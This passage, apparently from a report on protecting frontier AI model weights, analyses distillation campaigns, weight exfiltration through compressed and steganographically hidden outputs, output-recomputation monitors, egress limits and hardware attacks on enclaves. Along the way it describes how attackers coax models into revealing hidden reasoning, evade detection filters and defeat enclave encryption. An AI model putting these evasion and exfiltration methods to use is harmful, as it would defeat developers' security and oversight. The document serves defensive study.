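Distillers can also use the teacher in less direct ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they have used Claude to invent tens of thousands of tasks on which a student can practise by trial and error, and to grade the student's attempts. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling these transcripts the "most valuable kind of data" for distillers. With a transcript, the student can practise each step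 of the reasoning instead of seeing only the final answer.

The student learns the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of prompts the distiller sent. It does not get the teacher's weights or the methods that produced them, and it may learn nothing about subjects the distiller did not ask about. The student must also be a capable model already, and Anthropic concedes that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

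A distilled model will also probably lack the original's safeguards. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests from the teacher's refusals, but the distiller has little reason to collect them and can easily delete them from the data.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic made its first accusations of distillation, against the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three allegedly went through resellers, who spread the traffic over networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

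In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns, which the company attributed to seven Chinese laboratories. The figures in the last four rows come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
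|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 for the three companies |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the same 24,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
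| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June to July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |

Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

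The Alibaba accounts all used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). This is good evidence that the accounts belonged to one operation, but it doesn't by itself show who ran it.

Moonshot and DeepSeek had also changed their methods by the summer. Infobae reports that both allegedly passed their own customers' requests on to Claude. Genuine requests vary, so they are harder to detect than thousands of near-identical prompts.

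In the campaign that OpenAI linked to people at Moonshot, the operators manipulated the models to try to make them reproduce their hidden reasoning, according to the company's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, with peaks on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said the attempts were not necessarily successful and gave no success rate.

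The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) lists Gemini, Claude, GPT and Grok among the targets. The agencies name six companies, say the Chinese government was likely aware of what the companies were doing, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

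### How good is the evidence?

The accused companies have said little. In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. In October, Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

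Outsiders cannot check most of the attributions, because the developers have not published their logs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of a link to Moonshot. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic cites distillation as a reason to limit chip exports, a policy it already supported.

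At least one claim in the advisory can't be right as written. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

There is better evidence that the weakness existed. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and got models from all three to reveal hidden reasoning. The same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the findings. This supports the claim that somebody could have extracted reasoning in July, but the tests don't show who did.

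The exchange counts are also weaker evidence about training than they seem. Some of the traffic may have come from a reseller's other customers. Some was ordinary work. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to develop its training infrastructure, and MiniMax used it for everyday programming. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. Large, coordinated campaigns probably took place, since several companies and agencies describe similar ones, but their effect on the resulting models is much less certain.

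### Defences that act during the theft

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly three million requests a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 each. Under a cap of 100 a day, the same traffic would have required about 30,000 accounts. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic says that some networks control hundreds of thousands of accounts. So a rate limit mainly makes distillers pay for more accounts, and a strict one would also hamper honest customers whose software sends many requests.

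Developers can therefore look for signs that accounts are acting together, such as shared payment methods, synchronized requests or variations on one prompt. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. Quick bans can end a campaign early, but Alibaba's peak rate would produce about 250,000 exchanges in two hours, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in the February report. Attackers can also study detection systems, and Carlini and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers had often evaded systems of this kind.

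Sharing information helps because a campaign can look small to each company that sees only part of it. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records.

Restricting outputs protects the most valuable material directly. Some services send a model's reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request so the model can continue. The July campaigns exploited this arrangement. Anthropic has since tightened it, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. With its newest models, new API accounts can no longer edit certain parts of an earlier conversation, and older models with weaker protections can't read newer models' reasoning. Classifiers also block requests that try to make Claude write out its reasoning.

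Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic measured this itself, on its own platform, and its measurement would probably miss any extraction method it had not yet detected. Anthropic also admitted that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around its defences, CNN Chile reports. The figure concerns reasoning, and distillers can still train on final answers, which the service has to send.

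Distillers can also switch to another company's models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Anthropic's restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. The report relies largely on anonymous sources, and no public technical evidence confirms it. If it is right, Anthropic's restrictions protected Anthropic more than they slowed the distillers.

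Defences against distillation can also affect honest customers. Anthropic puts the false positive rate of its classifiers below 0.1 per cent, so they could block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that developers who suspect distillation subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful as training data. This is riskier, because a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies add that the Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

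### Marks that identify a copy afterwards

Watermarks and fingerprints help only after a model has been copied. A watermark in a model's text is a slight statistical preference for some tokens over others. For example, a secret rule might divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model would choose from the favoured half a little more often than usual. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 500 would fall in the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a count of 600 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

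A student model trained on enough watermarked answers may pick up the watermark's preference for certain words, and the developer can then test the student's text for it. The distiller can weaken the watermark by rewording the answers or mixing them with other data. A stronger preference is easier to detect but also more likely to make the answers worse for paying customers.

A fingerprint is a prearranged response to a secret prompt, in effect a backdoor that the developer plants for an honest purpose. It usually survives if someone copies the weight file, since the copy contains the same weights. A distilled student will probably lack it, because the distiller never sent the secret prompt. Fingerprints are therefore better evidence of stolen weights than of distillation. (Anthropic uses "behavioral fingerprinting" for something else, recognising distillers by their traffic.)

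Similar outputs are weak evidence of copying unless the developer deliberately marked its model's outputs. IBTimes UK notes that similarity alone does not establish that one company trained on another's answers. The public web contains a lot of chatbot-written text, so a model can pick up another model's habits without anyone trying to copy it. Even a convincing match gives the developer only grounds for a complaint, and most of the allegations are that companies in another country breached service agreements.

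### Is it still worth guarding the weights?

If distillation could reproduce a model closely and cheaply, nobody would need to steal its weights. The best public test case is Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it, which Moonshot denies. Moonshot reports that K3 trailed the best closed models overall but beat Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects. If the agencies are right, a distilled model can outperform the model it learned from on one kind of task and still fall short on others.

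Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5's hacking abilities, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another developer's model. CAISSI, a US government centre that tests AI models, later rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations, according to CNN Chile. The safeguards on Fable 5 did not keep GLM-5.3 from becoming dangerous, though the rating compares GLM-5.3 only with other open-weight models and doesn't show how close it came to Fable 5.

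Both companies also do their own research, so distillation cannot account for all of their models' results. Measuring its contribution would require comparing the same student trained with and without the teacher's answers. None of the public accusations includes such an experiment.

On this evidence, distillation makes it less worthwhile to steal a model that is already on sale, since a competitor can get some of its abilities without a break-in. But a thief who steals the model file gets all of its abilities at once, including those nobody has thought to ask about, and can train other models on its outputs with no rate limits, hidden reasoning or risk of a ban. This advantage grows as defences against distillation improve.

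Distillation also requires access to the teacher model. If a developer keeps its newest model for internal research, outsiders can't collect its answers, so a competitor who wants that model has to steal the weights, either directly or through someone with access to them.

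## Can theft be slowed or detected as the weights leave a server?

A thief who breaks into a server that runs a frontier model still has to get the weights out. The weights fill a terabyte or more, while the server normally sends text, which takes up about three kilobytes a page. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, pointed out that this is unusual because most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small. A developer might therefore be able to cap uploads from its inference servers tightly enough that even an attacker in full control of the servers could not remove the model, while customers still got their answers.

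The time a theft takes is

T = S / r,

where S is the size of the file and r is the rate at which the attacker can send data without anyone noticing. One terabyte at one megabyte a second takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. If the thief first compresses the file to a sixteenth of its size, the transfer takes about 17 hours. These figures are arithmetic, not measurements of a real server. Defenders work mainly on r, by capping the traffic or inspecting it, while a thief can also reduce S.

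### Shrinking the file

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, sometimes to a quarter of their original size. Compressing them much further is impractical for a commercial service, because the server uses the compressed weights for every answer and can't repair them each time. A thief, however, has to repair them only once. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests how much this helps a thief.

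The researchers replaced small groups of weights with references to a shared list of typical groups, which takes far less space than storing the weights themselves. To decompress the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the list, then trained the model further until it recovered some of its lost ability. They tried this on two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba and measured the remaining ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

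| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight, which the paper rounds up to 16-fold compression. Compressing to that size with AQLM, a leading method for models that have to stay fast, left the score no better than guessing. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens of training, about one seven-thousandth of what Alibaba used to train the original. The same training applied to random weights produced a score no better than guessing, so the recovered ability came from the compressed file.

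The larger model lost much more performance when compressed. It dropped five points at 5-fold compression and 22 at 11-fold, and AQLM did about as well except at the smallest size. The researchers repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, which may explain the difference. Even so, the evidence that a thief can shrink a model about 16-fold with little loss in performance comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

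The paper's upper figure of 100-fold has weaker support. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier version by Brown and Mazeika, claimed up to 16-fold. The higher figure is based on how closely the rebuilt weights match the originals rather than on what the rebuilt model can do. By that measure, larger models compress better, and Meta's Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. However, the researchers lacked the resources to fully test the Llama 3 models. If the pattern holds for frontier models, which are larger still, compression would help a thief far more than the table suggests.

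### From months to days

To turn these ratios into time, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that the developer inspects outgoing traffic and allows only normal-looking answers. The thief therefore has to hide the data inside answers to accounts that the thief controls, a technique known as steganography. The theft then takes

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s) days.

M is the size of the model, and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the amount of data one user receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

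For a model like GPT-4, the researchers assume 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 terabytes), compression to one thirty-second of that size, and a hidden share of one tenth. They assume the thief has up to 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 per cent of an assumed 100 million daily users. The times below come from putting these assumptions into the formula.

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
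|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper's main claim, that compression cuts the time for a theft from months to days, applies to a service that sends images as well as text. A thief limited to text would still need about six months. The assumed compression is also slightly more than the 28-fold compression that lowered the smaller model's MMLU score by eight points. At 14-fold compression, the theft would take over a year if the service sent only text and about eight days if it also sent images.

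If a separate machine generates images and speech, the server that holds the language model's weights needs to send out only text. The researchers therefore recommend physically separating the two machines and limiting the traffic between them.

They also assume that the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, so the thief succeeds with probability

0.999^T.

The chance of finishing undetected is about 0.2 per cent for a theft that takes 6,000 days and 83 per cent for one that takes 188. The daily chance of detection is a guess, and the researchers acknowledge that it should rise with the attacker's activity. Compressing a frontier model on a hacked server takes a lot of computation, which might expose the thief.

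### Altering the weights to frustrate a thief

The same researchers tried changing the model so that it would be harder to steal or easier to trace. In one experiment they trained a small model to make its weights less correlated with one another, because compressors use those correlations to shrink a file. This made the model 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Even if the compressed file were a full 10 per cent larger, a ten-day transfer would take only 11 days.

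Another defence, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, keeps changing the weights during a theft. Some of a language model's matrices can be changed together without affecting its answers; a similar ambiguity kept Carlini and colleagues from recovering an exact last layer. If the developer makes such a change every few minutes, pieces that a thief copies at different times no longer fit together. However, the researchers found that a thief could convert each piece to a standard form before sending it. They restored a single layer this way with a few dozen training steps. Restoring a whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may make theft more difficult, but they do not consider it sufficient alone.

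They had more success with a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer loaded that copy. Computing one takes a tenth of a second on a single AI chip. The developer could give every server its own mark and, if the model turned up elsewhere, identify which server it leaked from and when. The mark was still fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. That was also a weak test for this kind of theft, because repairing the compressed models took between 50 million and a billion tokens. If the watermark doesn't survive compression and repair, it would be useful only against thieves who leave the weights unchanged.

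### Recomputing the answers

A developer that wants to catch the theft in progress has to recognise answers that carry hidden data. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, suggested having a language model read the outgoing text and flag anything improbable. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For n tokens with predicted probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

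exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

The filter gives a long string of encoded numbers a higher score than ordinary prose. It takes little compute, but an attacker can evade it by hiding the data in fluent prose.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The developer has the model, so it can work out what the model should have written and compare that with what the server sent.

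The software picks each token from the model's probabilities using a random number. A formula generates these numbers from a starting value called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. In the proposed system, a gateway records each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted machine repeats the calculation for a random sample of these records. If the server returned "beside" where the model and the seed produce "on", something is wrong.

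The trusted machine checks each token on the assumption that all the earlier ones were correct, so one discrepancy doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison. It can also check all the positions at once, because the whole answer already exists. This makes roughly three to five times better use of the hardware than writing the answer did. Nor does the developer have to check everything. If 1 per cent of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, since

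1 − 0.99^460 ≈ 0.99.

### Why honest answers differ

The comparison is complicated because computers don't always repeat a calculation exactly. They round numbers at every step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends partly on how many customers they are serving at that moment.

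These differences rarely change the chosen token, but a tiny error can change it when two tokens are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 per cent of the points in the answers, there was only one continuation. When they ran a Llama model on their own machine, the figure was 99.8 per cent.

An attacker can hide data in this honest variation, because the checker has to tolerate it. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely it is that an honest server would have produced each token from the given seed, and they flag tokens that fall below a threshold. If k different tokens would pass at some position, the attacker can convey at most

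log₂ k bits

there. One acceptable token conveys nothing, and two convey one bit. In a 500-token answer with two acceptable tokens at ten positions and one everywhere else, the attacker could hide ten bits. Without a check, the limit would be about 16 bits per token, or 8,000 bits in all.

The researchers set this up as a game to make the claim precise. An insider controls the server and receives a random string of n bits, which stands in for the weights. The insider writes an answer, and a "warden" decides whether to flag it. If the answer gets through, a partner outside tries to reconstruct the string, and the two win only if every bit is correct. A warden is secure at level (α, ε) if

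P(it flags an honest answer) ≤ α and P(the attackers win) − 2^−n ≤ ε.

The term 2^−n is the chance of guessing the string. The guarantee holds for any way of hiding data, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate the attacker's method. The most general version holds even if the partner knows the seed.

### How much the check slows a thief

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 real chat prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, about one in a thousand honestly generated tokens got the worst possible score, so they added a middle category, "suspicious", for tokens that score badly but are among the model's most likely choices. If the category covers the eight most likely tokens, an attacker can get at most three bits out through each suspicious token.

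For that model, the check cut the amount an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum. If a model were one terabyte and the server sent out a terabyte of text per day, stealing the model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. Its abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01 per cent. *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, an online discussion of the work, also gives about 0.01 per cent. The rate applies to individual tokens, so at 1 per cent a 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average, while at 0.01 per cent about one such answer in 20 would contain one. At either rate, one flagged token can't justify shutting down a server, so a security team would have to look for servers or accounts with too many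 flagged tokens.

The 200-day figure also assumes that the thief sends the whole terabyte. Rinberg and colleagues treat the weights as incompressible, but with 16-fold compression, the transfer would take 12.5 days. In the earlier example of an early theft, the thief had nine months alone with a new model. A 200-day transfer would use up more than six of those months, while a 12-day transfer would hardly matter. Recomputation may protect the model or only give the security team a couple of weeks to respond, depending largely on how well frontier models compress. Nobody has published a test of how well they do.

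A busy commercial service may also offer more places to hide data than the researchers' own machines did, as the comparison between 4o-mini and Llama suggests. Their tests did not include speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely draft, so more tokens would pass.

### Conditions for trusting the check

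The check is reliable only if the machine that performs it is secure, and someone who has broken into the inference servers may be able to break into that machine too. But the machine doesn't serve customers, so it can run simple, slow code and stay almost entirely disconnected. It only needs to send out a verdict, so its own traffic is easy to restrict.

The gateway also has to log every outgoing message accurately, and the attacker must not be able to alter the logs or predict which messages the developer will sample. Every answer has to match a customer's request, so that a server can't send messages nobody asked for. The attacker must not control the seeds either, because an attacker who could keep trying seeds could pass on information through answers that look legitimate. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since its general threat model lets outside attackers choose seeds. A service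 that lets customers set seeds would probably have to withdraw that option.

Even under these conditions, the method covers only data hidden in a model's answers. It excludes copies taken from a developer's laptop or a backup, signals sent through the timing of answers, and physical theft, and it does not help against distillation.

Rinberg and colleagues present the method as one layer of protection that could help a developer move from RAND's SL3 to SL4. The same comparison would also catch a server that has a bug or runs the wrong version of a model, so a company might install the check for reliability alone.

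### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

Anthropic's use of bandwidth limits is the best documented of any developer's. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter security standard called ASL-3, it introduced what its report *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These limit the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic listed more than 100 new controls, many of them established practice elsewhere, but described this one as more experimental.

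In the accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it expected "over time" to reach limits on outgoing data so low that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. It was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls in general. It said that setting a limit had already forced it to find out how data left its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

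Anthropic did not publish its limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The main difficulty is that any limit must allow the traffic customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post about a paper by Rinberg, Carlini and three colleagues, estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A limit at that level would delay a theft by only one day.

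In practice an attacker could use only the gap between normal traffic and the limit, because taking more would stop customers getting answers and somebody would notice. If normal traffic is a terabyte a day and the developer sets the limit 20 per cent higher to allow for busy periods, the gap is 200 gigabytes a day. That is enough to take a one-terabyte model in five days, or in seven and a half hours after 16-fold compression. The gap would be wider at quiet times of day.

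The post proposes solving this by compressing the customers' text too. A machine inside the protected area would compress the answers before they cross the restricted link, and another machine outside would restore them. If the text shrank to a tenth of its size, the developer could set the limit ten times lower without affecting customers. A second round of compression would not help a thief who had already compressed the weights.

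### Ways around a limit

Limiting how much data each server can send is not enough if an attacker controls many servers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, each server would have to send only 100 megabytes, which takes 100 seconds at a megabyte a second, too little time for any security team to respond. An attacker could realistically control that many servers because those in a data centre usually run the same software and so share the same flaws. The developer therefore needs to limit the combined traffic at the few points where data leaves the site.

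A developer has to copy a new model to every data centre that will run it, and a limit that stopped a thief would also stop these legitimate transfers unless the developer made an exception. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post, argues that Anthropic sends Claude's weights to many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and infers this partly from the number of regions where Amazon offers the model. Each data centre has its own connections to the outside. The exception is also an attractive target, because an attacker who can pass off a theft as a routine delivery avoids the limit. The draft SL5 standard therefore calls for sending large transfers on encrypted physical media, but that is a slow way to supply dozens of commercial sites.

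Servers also send out logs of their activity, which engineers use to find faults. A participant in *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter* agreed that the weights could also leave through these logs. Recomputing the customers' answers would not reveal data hidden in the logs, so they would need their own limits and checks.

The growth of AI use is a problem for every version of the idea. In a discussion of Greenblatt's proposal, one participant called it a core assumption that a developer's total output is roughly the same size as the weights. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimated 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data centre per day in 2026, against weights of 1 to 10 terabytes. The estimate depends partly on an assumption, which the commenter called naive, that output had grown about 16-fold in eight months. But if output does grow faster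 than models do, a limit will delay a thief for less time. For example, if output doubled while the weights stayed the same size, a limit tied to customer traffic would delay a thief half as long. Recomputation has the same problem, since it restricts hidden data to a fraction of the total output.

As Karvonen points out, weights can also leave a data centre on a hard drive, which none of these limits would prevent. A few portable drives can hold several terabytes, so an employee or an intruder could carry out in a bag data that would take months to send through a restricted connection. Physical security makes this harder, and encryption can make a stolen drive useless as long as the key is not on it.

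## Can a model run on hardware whose operator cannot read the weights?

Encryption protects weights on a drive or on their way between data centres, but not while the model is running. An ordinary processor can only multiply numbers it can read, so the server has to decrypt the weights and keep them in memory while it serves customers.

Many developers also run their models on rented machines. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, a guide to one of the company's AI services, whoever supplies the machines can normally read anything in their memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the program and its data inside an enclave, an area that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine, its operating system and the people who administer it.

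### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running a model this way. Pattern Labs, a security company, has since renamed itself Irregular. The design can hide customers' questions as well as the weights, but only the weights matter here. It works in six steps:

1. Engineers write a small program that loads and runs models, and they calculate hashes of it. These hashes are its "measurement". The program contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it.
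2. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. The decryption key stays in a separate key management system.
3. The server starts the program inside an enclave. The hardware blocks every other program from the enclave's memory and switches off the debugging tools that could reveal what is happening inside.
4. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the system. This signed statement is the attestation. It also includes a new public key, whose private half stays in the enclave.
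5. The key management system checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one the developer approved. If both are right, it encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
6. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

The server's operator carries all these messages but can't read the important ones. The operator also can't swap in a program that copies the weights, because a different program has a different measurement and will not receive the key.

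Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's H100 can form its own enclave. It went on sale with this feature in 2023, according to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk. In one arrangement, the GPU obtains the key itself and the main processor only passes along encrypted data. In another, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. A developer can also reserve an unprotected GPU for one enclave, but the weights then travel to it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is not completely secure.

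*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that Nvidia's design for protected GPUs encrypts the connections to the GPU but only controls access to the GPU's own memory. The weights are stored there unencrypted because the chip reads them for every token, and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Someone who got past the access control, for instance by probing the hardware, could read them directly. The protection also covers only a single group of linked chips. Nvidia's largest protected group fills one rack, so a model spread over several racks sends data between them without this encryption. Outside researchers have started to examine the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they tested whether data stayed protected between the processor and the GPU, and they reported their findings to Nvidia.

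### Whom the developer still has to trust

Confidential computing lets a developer run a model without having to trust everyone who administers the server, but the developer must trust the chip makers completely. Attestation is reliable only if the manufacturer keeps the hardware's signing key secure. A flaw in the chip, or tampering before delivery, could expose the weights even if every attestation check passed.

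The program inside the enclave must read the weights to work, so the developer also has to trust it not to send them out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect its source code. Somebody could still change the program while turning the source code into a working file. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party does the conversion separately and checks that the results are identical.

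The key management system may be the easiest target. If it belongs to the same cloud account as the encrypted weights, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can change the rule about who receives the key, then decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. The developer could run its own key system elsewhere, but would have to build it well and connect to it over an outside network. The remaining option is to put the key system inside an enclave too, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose their keys when they shut down.

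Old versions of the enclave program are a less obvious danger. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in version 1 and installs version 2, but forgets to remove version 1 from the approved list. An attacker can then start version 1, receive the key because that version is still approved, and use the flaw to get the weights.

None of this covers copies outside the system, such as those on the machines that trained the model.

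### Early attacks and early defences

Researchers were looking for ways to get around protected hardware, and to copy models from unprotected hardware, well before developers ran language models in enclaves. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) described an attack that recorded the traffic between an Intel processor and its memory. The data were encrypted, but the pattern of memory accesses showed which parts of a program were running. The attack worked only on programs whose behaviour depended on the secret data. A typical neural network performs much the same operations whatever its weights are, so its memory accesses are more likely to reveal its architecture than its weights.

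Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hermes, that recorded the unencrypted data passing between a processor and a GPU and rebuilt a neural network exactly. Other researchers used power consumption or the way a GPU switches between tasks, but these side channels typically leaked only indirect information, and only under strong assumptions. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists a later side-channel attack, HyperTheft, under 2024. It stole weights from an enclave by studying encrypted memory.

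Early defences for GPUs were incomplete. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* found that many prototypes had no support from the chip's manufacturer and left data in GPU memory unencrypted. The designs also often failed to clear the memory between tasks. Built-in support from Nvidia was therefore an advance, and OpenAI asked for it in its 2024 list of research needs.

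### Cheap attacks on protected chips

Since late 2024, researchers have shown that someone who can open a server may need very little money to defeat its enclaves. SecurityWeek reported that BadRAM broke the protection of AMD processors with $10 of equipment. The same researchers then developed Battering RAM, a device that goes between a memory module and its socket and costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work. WireTap and TEE.fail, both by teams from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, record memory traffic with a similar device in the same position.

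| Attack | Disclosed | Cost of equipment | Protected processors affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Late 2024 | $10 | AMD |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel, with older DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with current DDR5 memory |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, so defenders can no longer assume that only a well-funded laboratory can build it.

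In WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, the guarantee that failed was the secrecy of encrypted memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way server processors encrypt. The encrypted value c depends only on a fixed key k, the memory address a and the data p:

c = E(k, a, p).

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times. If an address only ever holds a 0 or a 1, an observer sees just two encrypted values there and needs to learn only once which is which. With enough of these matches between encrypted and original values, the observer has a dictionary and can read secrets without knowing k. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel dropped this protection so that the protected memory could grow from 512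 megabytes to a terabyte.

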